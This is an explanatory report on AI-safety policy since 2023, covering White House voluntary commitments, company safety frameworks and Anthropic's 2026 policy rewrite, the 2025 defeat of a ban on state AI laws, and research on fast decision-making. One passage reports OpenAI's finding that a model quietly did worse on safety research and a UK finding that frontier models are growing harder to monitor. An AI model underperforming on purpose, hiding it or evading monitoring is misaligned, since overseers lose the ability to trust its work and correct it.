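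The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, to guard unreleased model weights, to reward people who reported flaws and to help users recognise AI-generated content. But the July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023) on the day of the announcement, Zients said the government would use "every lever" to enforce the commitments, but the White House had no exact plan for doing so. Aguirre called the commitments "not nearly up to the task".

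A year later Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, found that most companies were technically keeping most of their promises, often in a weak form. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* gives his examples. OpenAI paid people to report bugs but excluded problems with the models themselves. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments explicitly mention this. Meta replied that it tested for related hacking skills. Several people who spoke to Transformer still thought the commitments had been a good first step, because they came sooner than a law could have and let officials see a policy in use before making it binding.

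Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had done what it promised. Apple's signing in July 2024 had brought the number of companies to sixteen. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero.

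These figures measure disclosure more than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with good security may prefer not to describe it. Some of the eleven zeros went to firms that largely do not develop their own models. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because the companies that did better might have done the same work without them. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor them or tell the public about progress. They suggest requiring companies to publish a progress report after six months. Adding that in 2023 would have taken a paragraph of text and probably little extra negotiation.

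Biden's executive order of 30 October went further by directing developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government and telling agencies to develop standards for testing. Officials prepared it over months of meetings. Fortune (2023) reports that Biden's cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI twice, and that a final Oval Office review scheduled for 30 minutes lasted 70.

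The people around Biden described several things that had alarmed him and his staff. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) traces the order to March 2023, when Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, demonstrated ChatGPT to him. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* describes how, after Bing's chatbot urged a journalist to leave his wife, Bruce Reed, the aide in charge of AI strategy, began to think that people were not worried enough. Reed then invited the technology critic Tristan Harris and two colleagues to brief him. He also told Fortune that Biden had found "plenty more to worry about" in a *Mission: Impossible* sequel about a rogue AI, which they watched together. If the letter or the statement influenced the order, it was one of many influences, and ChatGPT was almost certainly a larger one.

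Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. He could issue it quickly because it didn't need Congress, and for the same reason Trump could revoke it on his first day back in office. The government's AI testing centre at NIST, which Biden's officials set up as they carried out the order, continued under a new name. Wang and colleagues note that the companies' voluntary commitments also remain formally in place. The government could not enforce them, so Trump had little reason to cancel them.

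### Company safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, on 19 September 2023. The company promised that if a model reached a defined level of dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help with making biological weapons, it would put stricter safeguards in place before going further, or pause if it could not do so in time. It defined the first levels in detail and left the higher ones until it knew more about the models.

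OpenAI adopted a framework broadly similar to Anthropic's within three months, and Google DeepMind did so within eight. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised governments that they would write such policies, setting out how they would assess severe risks and at what point they would act. By March 2026 eleven other companies had followed Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Measured by the number of documents, this is the most impressive result of any of the voluntary efforts, but their contents vary and many of the later ones are much less strict.

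Anthropic's own policy did change how the company acted. In May 2025 it switched on the stricter safeguards for the first time, including software that screens requests and answers for content about chemical and biological weapons. That same month it made its security standard easier to meet by amending a footnote so that the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, according to its list of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). In an earlier entry, from October 2024, Anthropic reported some small lapses in the first year, such as finishing a round of tests three days late.

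On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous, because its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge but slower experiments did not show clearly whether they were dangerous. Second, politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels were beyond any one company. RAND, for example, had judged that the highest of its five security levels was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models, and that "with the rapid advance of AI" unilateral promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

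In 2023, Anthropic had also cited the speed of AI progress as a reason for writing the policy. Urgency can therefore lead a company to make a safety promise and later abandon it.

The old promise had been weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second extended this to any competitor about to reach one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund doubted that the company would ever have paused. They also pointed out that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have been very expensive, which gave Anthropic a reason not to do so.

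The new policy keeps the existing safeguards and adds public reports on overall risk every three to six months and a list of safety goals that the company calls non-binding. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer honesty about its limits to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Anthropic revised the policy again in April to make clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company is with or without a policy.

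The retreat is hard to blame on how quickly Anthropic wrote the first version. Another year of drafting in 2023 would not have shown that tests for biological danger would be inconclusive in 2026, because the models being tested did not exist yet. But more thought might have produced a franker text, with the escape clause in the main body instead of a footnote.

### The part that became law

In 2025 California passed SB 53, New York passed the RAISE Act, and the EU published a code of practice that explains how developers can meet the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. All three call for frontier developers to publish or document frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says its own policy helped inform these measures. It has an interest in saying so, but Williams and Freund also describe the company frameworks as a foundation for them. Defenders of voluntary commitments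 had predicted roughly this outcome, in which companies try out a practice and legislators who need a workable rule copy it.

The laws make it somewhat harder for the companies that started the practice to abandon it. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so rewriting its own policy in February 2026 did not release it from them. California also requires developers to report regularly on catastrophic risk. But a duty to publish a plan is much weaker than a promise to stop. The two American laws have also had to withstand federal attempts to override state rules on AI.

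### A verdict from inside the movement

In spring 2026, a member of the movement who had helped launch the idea of responsible scaling policies wrote *Have we already lost?*, a three-part series. The first part describes the plan its author had believed in two years earlier. The movement would use conditional promises by companies to buy time, use moderately powerful AI to speed up safety research during that time, and then turn the research into technical and political solutions. It would also put much of its effort into Anthropic, partly because Anthropic could pioneer the promises. One reader objected that this had been the plan of one circle in Berkeley, not of the whole field.

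*Have we already lost?* argues that the promises have largely failed. Most of the policies that followed Anthropic's were less strict, many do not mention withdrawing a model, xAI has plausibly violated its own policy, and even Anthropic has loosened the original. The second instalment says other parts of the plan also went badly. AI advanced quickly, the most ambitious technical research did not succeed, the movement became too dependent on Anthropic, and the Trump administration opposed or revoked much of what the author had counted as progress in American policy. Readers disputed the claim about dependence on Anthropic, at least for people who work on policy and public opinion.

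Even so, the author answers no to the title's question. Government testing institutes and company safety teams have mostly survived, and many have grown. The American public remains very sceptical of AI and of big technology companies. Hardly anyone in power wants to die in a catastrophe, so most would oppose a system they knew was dangerous. Fast progress has also made the risks easier to see. In 2024 researchers had to rely on academic demonstrations, but in 2026 they could point to Mythos. European governments also seem more willing to defy the United States than they were, which might matter if they became convinced of the danger.

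The series also gives some technical reasons for hope. Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI, and improvised methods of controlling models have worked for longer than some people expected. *Have we already lost?* described models' written reasoning as fairly honest and reported that nobody had seen them deliberately sabotage a company's work. Later evidence has weakened these reasons the most. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and in December the UK institute reported that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The institutional reasons for hope have held up better, and they depend more on the public bodies founded in 2023 than on the promises companies made that year.

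### Did the alarm come too soon?

By the middle of 2023, some people in the movement already worried that the campaign had succeeded too early, because news coverage made extinction sound imminent when it might be decades away. They feared that if nothing terrible had happened by 2028, the politicians who had taken up the warning would look silly and be harder to convince when the danger was real. Others replied that AI would be so impressive by then that nobody would think the warning foolish. The counterargument was that people who enjoyed impressive and apparently harmless AI might become less willing to believe in the risk.

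By December 2026 this false-alarm effect had not clearly appeared. American policy turned away from safety in 2025, but that followed a change of president and what Anthropic described as a new emphasis on competitiveness and growth. Little evidence suggests that officials lost patience waiting for a catastrophe. Because AI has advanced quickly, the warning now looks less premature than it did to its critics in 2023.

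Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, argues that the movement sounded the alarm before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into politics. The article was prompted by an attack in April, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house and many people online cheered. It suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result. One attack is weak evidence for that, and the article points out that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to comparable violence against oil executives. It has better evidence that the movement lacks a broad coalition. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco that March drew at most a couple of hundred people, even though the city has a long history of protest and plenty of hostility to AI companies.

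Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argues against the coalition. He told Transformer that a popular movement would tend to stop campaigning on the risk of extinction and take up causes that draw larger crowds, such as opposition to data centres. He thinks the movement's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could ruin both.

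Defenders of the 2023 statements can also reply that attention would have moved on while the movement built its coalition. Governments' attention did move on. Trump revoked Biden's order only 22 months after Biden first saw ChatGPT, so organisers who had spent two years preparing would have presented their case to an administration that did not want to hear it. The public, however, has stayed concerned. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which American voters felt even worse about AI than about ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. They worry mostly about jobs, surveillance and their children, which the 2023 statements hardly addressed.

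The movement could publish a letter and a one-sentence statement and still build a coalition, because the two texts took little of the time and money that a coalition would need. Much of Transformer's complaint is about the years before 2023, when members preferred private meetings with researchers and officials to talking to the public. John Sherman, one of the organisers it quotes in favour of a broader movement, was a television producer who knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time.

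## How was a ban on US state AI laws stopped in 2025?

In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to President Trump's budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. AI safety groups helped organise the opposition, and one group's legal analysis probably helped undo a compromise that might have saved the ban. But the Republican senators who decided the matter seem to have cared mostly about children, musicians and states' rights. Supporters of a ban have tried again several times, but Congress had not passed one by December 2026.

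### What the ban would have done

The House version would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing laws on AI, including laws they had already passed. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 200 state laws that the ban would probably have overridden. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number of state AI laws at nearly 100. Forty state attorneys general from both parties warned that states would lose rules on AI-generated explicit images, deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and scam calls.

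Congress often overrides state laws, but it normally replaces them with a federal rule, as it did with food labels in 1990. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, it had almost never overridden them without a replacement. Supporters of the ban argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies down and help China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sympathised with the wish for simpler rules but called the ban "far too blunt an instrument", since Congress had no plan of its own.

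Republicans put the ban in the budget bill because the Senate can pass such bills through a procedure called reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most laws need. But the Byrd Rule excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget, and an official called the parliamentarian advises on which provisions break it. The *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* reproduces the House text, which places the ban beside $500 million for modernising the federal government's computers. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, expected the parliamentarian to reject this version, so he tied the ban to $500 million in new grants for broadband and AI infrastructure.

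By late June, the text threatened only states that accepted some of the new money. Those states could lose their share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband fund if they kept regulating AI. Montana and New York were due to get similar amounts from that fund, but Montana's share equalled 22% of its state budget and New York's only 0.3%. If the text worked as Cruz's committee intended, New York and California could have refused the new grants and kept their AI safety laws, while poorer rural states would have found the money harder to refuse. The Senate vote may therefore have done less to protect New York's and California's safety laws than people usually assume, though the House version would have blocked those laws outright.

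### Why opponents had only weeks

Few people noticed the ban before the House passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the bill and later said she would have voted no if she had known what was in it. People who did notice often assumed that the Byrd Rule would keep the ban out of the bill, but the parliamentarian let it through ten days before the Senate vote. Jason Van Beek, a lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute who had spent two decades as a senior Senate aide, told Obsolete that he was "shocked" by the ruling and had not expected to fight this battle so early.

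| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | A House committee approves the ban, and the first activists ask people to call their senators |
| 22 May | The House passes the budget bill by one vote |
| 5 June | Cruz's committee publishes a version tied to broadband money |
| 21 June | The parliamentarian allows the ban to stay in the bill |
| 26 June | The parliamentarian reopens the ruling, and Republicans narrow the text |
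| 29 June | Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agree on a five-year ban with exemptions |
| 30 June | Blackburn abandons the deal |
| 1 July | The Senate removes the ban, 99 to 1 |
| 4 July | Trump signs the bill without it |

### Who opposed it

Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the ban, four Republicans could remove it. Most of the campaign therefore aimed to give a few Republicans a reason to break with Trump and Cruz.

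Republican state officials probably gave them the best one. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors, together a majority of the party's governors, wrote to congressional leaders. They praised the rest of the bill and objected only to losing the power to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote an open letter. She told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that her legislature had just passed a law to protect children from AI and would not meet again for two years. Several advocacy groups organised another letter, which lawmakers from all 50 states signed, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Two of these groups, Encode, which began as a youth organisation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safeguards,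 belong to the AI safety camp.

Child-safety groups supplied many of the signatures and much of the emotional appeal in the campaign against the ban. On 28 June, Encode AI (2025) announced a letter from more than 140 organisations, an effort it had led with Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. Senator Blackburn's office posted a copy on her website, which is good evidence that the letter reached her and that she found it useful. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) also describes an appeal by parents whose children had died after being harmed online. One of them, Megan Garcia, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

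The music industry ran a smaller campaign but had a well-placed ally in Blackburn, who wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The industry had championed that law, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Unions and tech workers also opposed the ban, and complained in Demand Progress' *140+ Tech Worker Groups, Unions & Advocates Oppose AI Law Moratorium* that Cruz's version was worse than the House's because it put broadband grants at risk. Axios (2025) reported that tying the ban to the grants "backfired" because it gave opponents a new argument and brought more scrutiny from the parliamentarian.

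Josh Hawley of Missouri was one of the first Republican senators to call for the ban's removal. On 26 June, Blackburn reportedly gave the majority leader a letter, also signed by Hawley and Rand Paul, asking him to drop it. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also opposed the ban, and two more Republicans had voiced concerns. So the ban was already close to defeat, and Cruz needed to win Blackburn back.

### The compromise that lasted a day

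On Sunday 29 June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and artists' likenesses. Blackburn accepted partly because she thought it would help her own Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

At 9:55 that evening, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, published *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), an analysis of the new text. The text exempted the laws that Blackburn cared about only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock pointed out that the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. The drafters might have meant the condition to apply only to the last item on their list of exempt laws, but a comma before the condition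 strongly suggested that it applied to every item. Arnold and Bullock concluded that the exemption probably would not protect the laws it named. Even if a court eventually ruled that the exemption did protect them, companies could first tie the states up in litigation.

On Monday, advocacy groups sent this analysis to the Senate's leaders. MacKenzie's *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium* describes a letter with a similar objection that more than 130 groups sent the same day. Meanwhile, Trump's populist supporters were pressing Blackburn. The Verge recounts that Mike Davis, a lawyer close to Trump, asked Steve Bannon for the first hour of Bannon's show, *War Room*, to "go in hard" on the ban. Both men reportedly called Blackburn's office. That night Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the ban altogether. The Senate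 voted after 4 a.m., about 30 hours after LawAI's analysis appeared.

Blackburn said there were "problems with the language", which fits LawAI's account. But a senator would rather cite bad drafting than admit to giving in to Bannon, and both kinds of pressure arrived on the same day, so the timing doesn't show which one changed her mind. Cruz said the deal would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, and blamed "outside interests". He listed China, California's governor and "transgender groups" as culprits but left out the Republican governors, so his list is poor evidence about who beat him.

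The final count also makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once he saw it would fail, and the one senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis, opposed the whole budget bill. The ban might have survived with a bare majority a few hours earlier. It would then have gone back to the House, where Greene had promised to vote against the bill if the ban was still in it. The House passed the bill by only 218 votes to 214, according to Inside Privacy, though Van Beek expected Greene to come under "unbelievable pressure" to give way.

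### Did phone calls help?

Some activists say hundreds of phone calls to congressional staff helped defeat the ban. People certainly called, and PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, was recruiting callers by mid-May, before the House voted. At the end of July, it reported over a thousand calls from constituents to their representatives but didn't say how many were about the ban (PauseAI US, 2025).

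The argument in the first call script was poorly chosen. *[urgent] Americans*, an appeal on a forum for effective altruists, asked people to call their senators and urge them to object to the ban under the Byrd Rule. One reader replied that the ban's supporters already knew about the rule and had a plan to get around it, and suggested arguments that might appeal to conservatives who care about states' rights. The reader was right on both counts, as Cruz got the ban past the parliamentarian and the governors made the case for states' rights.

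Many other people also called. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) reported that its members had called their senators. The digital-rights group Fight for the Future built a tool that connected callers automatically, and Bannon's show exists partly to get its audience to pressure Republicans. If calls changed any votes, conservative listeners probably deserve more of the credit than PauseAI's supporters, because the undecided votes were Republican. Calls plausibly helped, but the evidence shows only that people made them and that the ban then failed.

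PauseAI warned in its script that AI could cause mass harm "within the next few years", a clear sign that it felt urgency. For most of the coalition, the only deadline was the Senate's. The campaign is therefore good evidence about acting quickly, but much weaker evidence about the effects of believing that AI leaves little time.

### How much credit do AI safety groups deserve?

Transformer's editor had written on the Monday that the AI safety world "keeps losing every single major policy fight", and had to retract this within a day. The follow-up article credits Encode, ARI and LawAI, and says Blackburn might not have changed her mind without them. But it calls the result more a victory for opponents of the tech industry than for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to accept a ban that left laws protecting children and artists in place, and withdrew her support only when she learned that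 this one didn't. The article argues that a ban limited to laws on extreme risks would probably have passed.

That judgement seems fair. The safety groups did much of the organising, and LawAI made the most useful single contribution by finding the flaw in the text, which had to be done within hours. Others might have found it in time, since Common Sense Media also rejected the new wording on Monday. The safety groups could not have replaced the governors, the bereaved parents or Bannon's audience, and catastrophic risk hardly came up in the public debate.

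The coalition drew on earlier fights in the states. Encode and the campaigning arm of the Economic Security Project, another opponent of the ban, had both sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Obsolete suggests that SB 1047 was also a major inspiration for the ban. The coalition owed at least as much to state laws that other people had won. Tennessee's musicians and Paxton in Texas fought hard because they already had state laws to protect. The industry's allies gave all these groups a reason to oppose the ban by proposing to override almost all state AI laws at once.

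### Later attempts to override state laws

Two days after the vote, Axios (2025) wrote that Cruz and his allies had failed "for now". In August, tech companies and investors pledged $200 million to two political funds that would oppose AI sceptics in the 2026 elections. This looks like the kind of backlash that Ngo describes, though the companies had other reasons to spend the money.

At Trump's urging, Republican leaders next tried to put a ban in the annual defence bill, but they dropped it in December 2025. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reports that the coalition of child-safety groups, Trump's populist supporters, AI safety advocates and left-wing politicians had held together. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December that set up a team in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some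 broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make the law expensive to defend. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement. EPIC, a privacy group, said that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override parts of laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

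Meanwhile, members of Congress began to offer something in exchange for overriding state laws. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would override those laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The bill would also override state laws. A safety group might consider that trade worthwhile, whereas the 2025 ban offered nothing in return.

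Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act comes close to testing Transformer's bet. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could keep their protections for children and their rules for businesses that use AI. The groups that swayed Blackburn in 2025 would therefore have less reason to fight the bill, and safety groups would have fewer allies in defending the laws they care about most.

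The July 2025 vote has so far given the states 17 months, and the politics have shifted in their favour. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and on 19 November Trahan proposed that federal law set only a minimum, so states could keep any rule that protects people better. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. Under Trahan's proposal, someone would still have to decide which state laws are more protective, and the companies would have good reason to dispute each one.

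## What does research on fast decisions outside AI show?

Companies that make big decisions quickly tend to do slightly better than slow ones, but people who feel short of time tend to reason less well. Both findings can be true because a person can decide quickly without feeling rushed. Britain's emergency purchases in 2020 suggest that speed matters less than who decides and what they can do if they are wrong.

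### Companies that decide quickly

The classic study, *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989), compared only eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when their industry was changing so quickly that information soon went out of date. The researchers interviewed every senior manager at each firm and reconstructed one or two major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product. Four firms took six weeks to four months over each decision, and the other four took six to eighteen months.

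Eisenhardt found that fast teams considered more options than slow ones and often used more information, contrary to what most earlier theorists had assumed. The fast teams' information was about the present, such as that week's orders, cash and engineering progress. One slow team, by contrast, spent about six months forecasting technical trends.

The fast teams also compared several options at once. A firm that Eisenhardt calls Zap needed cash, so its managers negotiated with several possible partners while looking into bank loans, venture capital and a sale of shares. When their preferred partner withdrew, they quickly made a deal with their second choice. The managers of Presidential, a slow firm, spent nine months on a single product plan. When it collapsed, they had no alternative and spent another five months looking for one.

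Chief executives of the fast firms relied heavily on one or two experienced advisers. They tried to get their teams to agree, and made the choice themselves if that failed. The slow teams tended to wait for a consensus or a deadline, and two of their chief executives ended this very slow process with a snap decision. One of them chose a strategy he had never discussed with anyone in the firm.

Eisenhardt thought that anxiety slowed managers down, because people tend to put off choosing when the stakes are high and information is poor. In her view, the fast teams' habits gave them the confidence to act.

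All four fast firms grew strongly afterwards, while one slow firm went bankrupt and another's sales fell by 30%. Eisenhardt called this evidence "tenuous", since many other things affect a firm's sales. Managers of a healthy firm may also find it easier to decide. One slow firm recovered after it hired a more decisive chief executive, but the new chief executive also made other changes.

Baum and Wally (2003), in *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, studied far more firms, using data from 318 chief executives collected between 1996 and 2000. Fast decisions predicted later growth and profit, which makes it less likely that success caused the speed. But Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues note in *Deciding Fast* (2020) that the study used hypothetical choices. Executives may choose faster on paper than with real money at stake.

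The broadest evidence comes from *Fast or Slow?* (Kolev, Dykes and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 127 studies of speed in firms. The average effect of decision speed on performance was 0.21. If that figure is a correlation, as is usual in such work, decision speed accounts for only about 4% of the differences in performance between firms. The effect also varied with the setting and the researchers' methods.

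Some firms that decide quickly do badly. Shepherd and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Forbes, in which new firms that made fast decisions were less likely to survive. They also cite *The speed trap* (2002), for which Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning observed an internet start-up for 19 months. Its managers made decisions faster and faster, and the company eventually went bankrupt.

Shepherd and colleagues offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They asked two senior managers at each of 117 British firms about one recent major decision. One manager described how quickly the team had decided and the other judged the quality of the decision, so no manager could exaggerate both. On average, speed made no clear difference to quality. Faster decisions were better in fast-changing markets with plenty of resources, but worse in equally fast-changing markets with strong competition and few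 opportunities.

Their explanation is that a firm with resources to spare can correct a mistake that might ruin a firm in a hostile market. This is plausible, but the study measured quality by one manager's opinion, and 117 decisions is a small sample to divide by two market conditions at once. Another of its results supports Eisenhardt more simply, because the speed of a decision had almost no correlation (0.01) with how thoroughly the team had collected and analysed information.

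### People who feel rushed

All these studies concern how long a decision took, whereas laboratory psychologists more often study the effects of a deadline. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* describes Ordóñez and Benson's distinction between time constraints and time pressure. Any task with a deadline has a time constraint, but people are under time pressure only if the deadline causes stress and makes them feel they have to cope with a lack of time. Time pressure is close to perceived urgency, although it usually lasts for minutes instead of years.

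*A Meta-Analysis Of The Effect Of Time Pressure On Human Performance* (Szalma, Hancock and Quinn, 2008) combined 827 results from 125 publications. Time pressure made people faster but less accurate on tasks that involved perception or thinking. The overall harm was small, but the effect varied widely between studies.

People do worse under time pressure partly because they can do less in less time, but feeling rushed may also harm their thinking even when they have enough time. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, Gonthier (2023) gave 295 students 18 visual reasoning puzzles with no time limit, a 20-minute limit or a 10-minute limit. Twenty minutes was enough for almost everyone, as students without a limit took about 12 minutes on average. Yet the students with 20 minutes hurried from the first puzzle, finished in about 10 minutes and made more mistakes. Their average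 score was at about the 36th percentile of the group without a limit.

The students with a limit also used poorer strategies and felt less sure of their answers. They were less accurate even after Gonthier controlled for time spent on each puzzle, so the limit seems to have harmed their thinking as well as shortening it. Halving the limit to 10 minutes produced no statistically significant further drop, so most of the harm may come from having a visible deadline at all.

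Gonthier also cites evidence that people do worse if they merely believe that time is short. In one experiment, 163 students played a gambling game in which they had to learn which decks of cards paid best. All of them had two seconds for each choice. Students who heard beforehand that this was usually enough picked about 61 good cards out of 100, and those who heard that it was usually too little picked about 55. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the urgency critique, because only the belief differed between the groups.

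Stress may worsen the effect of time pressure. In *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025) had 42 students make decisions with objectively right answers, both under stress and in calm conditions. Some decisions involved judging whether a set of items could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. When the target was reachable, the share of right answers fell from 83% to 57% under both stress and time pressure, according to *Stressed and rushed?*, an article in Pursuit, from the researchers' university. The researchers had not planned to test the combination, so this result needs repeating.

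Medical studies use more realistic tasks, but their results conflict. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, people answered clinical questions first unaided and then with a search engine for medical literature. With the search engine, they got 65% right under low time pressure and 41% under high. Most of that gap arose because searching raised scores by 29 percentage points under low pressure but only 10 under high pressure, which suggests that rushed people had little chance to use the new information. But in *Do nurses reason ‘adaptively’ in time limited situations*, a 20-second limit had little effect on nurses' judgements in simulated emergencies. The limit was tight but sufficient, and the nurses may have coped by doing familiar work faster.

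### Vaccines and protective equipment in 2020

The British government made two very large sets of purchases in the first year of the Covid pandemic. In April 2020 it created the Vaccine Taskforce, later a model for the AI Taskforce, to secure vaccines that nobody had yet proved to work. That spring, other officials bought masks, gowns and gloves for hospitals that were running short. They set up a high-priority lane for offers that came through ministers, members of Parliament, peers or senior officials, because they thought these offers were more credible or urgent.

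Britain gave its first vaccination outside a trial on 8 December 2020, less than eight months after it set up the Vaccine Taskforce. In 2022 the National Audit Office (NAO), which examines government spending for Parliament, concluded that the vaccine programme had succeeded in getting early access to effective vaccines. The NAO was much more critical of how the government bought protective equipment. It reported in November 2020 that about one in ten suppliers in the high-priority lane (47 of 493) had won contracts, compared with fewer than one in a hundred ordinary applicants.

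| | Vaccine Taskforce | High-priority lane |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A small team led by Kate Bingham, an investor in new medicines, with specialists in vaccines and manufacturing | Officials from several departments, sorting thousands of offers from companies they often did not know |
| Conflicts of interest | Concerned a small number of named people, whose backgrounds were public | Could arise with any referral, and officials did not always record who had made it |
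| Records | Ministers from several departments approved purchases on the basis of business cases | The NAO found inadequate records of why officials had chosen some suppliers |
| Spreading of bets | Agreements for seven vaccines of four different types by December 2020 | Orders with many suppliers, most of them at the very high prices of that spring |

Ministers appointed Bingham, who was married to a Treasury minister, to lead the Vaccine Taskforce without open competition, and critics complained of cronyism. Some of the taskforce's choices also failed, and the government cancelled its order with Valneva in 2021. But Bingham's team had expected some of the vaccines to fail and bought several for that reason, much as Zap's managers had negotiated with several partners.

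Spreading orders among many suppliers did less to protect the buyers of masks and gowns, because all their orders depended on prices staying high and hospitals needing enormous quantities. The health department later wrote £8.7 billion off the value of equipment that had cost it £12.1 billion, and more than half of the loss came from falling prices. The high-priority lane was responsible for only part of this spending, and a fairer system for choosing suppliers would not have prevented most of the loss.

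The case against the lane is mainly about fairness and records. In January 2022 the High Court ruled the lane unlawful because it gave some companies an unjustified advantage, but the judge thought the two suppliers in the case would probably have won contracts anyway. The NAO found no evidence that ministers had taken part in the purchasing decisions it examined, but the records were so poor that officials could not easily show they had chosen honestly.

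The comparison is not quite fair to the people who bought the equipment. They had days, in a market where governments were outbidding one another, whereas Bingham's team had several months while companies ran their trials. The buyers were short of time partly because the national stockpile, designed for influenza, lacked some of what hospitals needed. Like the slow computer firms, the government had left itself only rushed choices. But people in both efforts believed that lives depended on their speed, so perceived urgency cannot explain why the vaccine effort went so much better.

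### When speed did little harm

Preparation and experience seem to have mattered most. Eisenhardt's fast managers already knew their firms' figures, the nurses knew their work, and Bingham had spent years judging new medicines. None of them had to learn the subject during the emergency. The students solving puzzles and the officials dealing with unfamiliar suppliers lacked this advantage.

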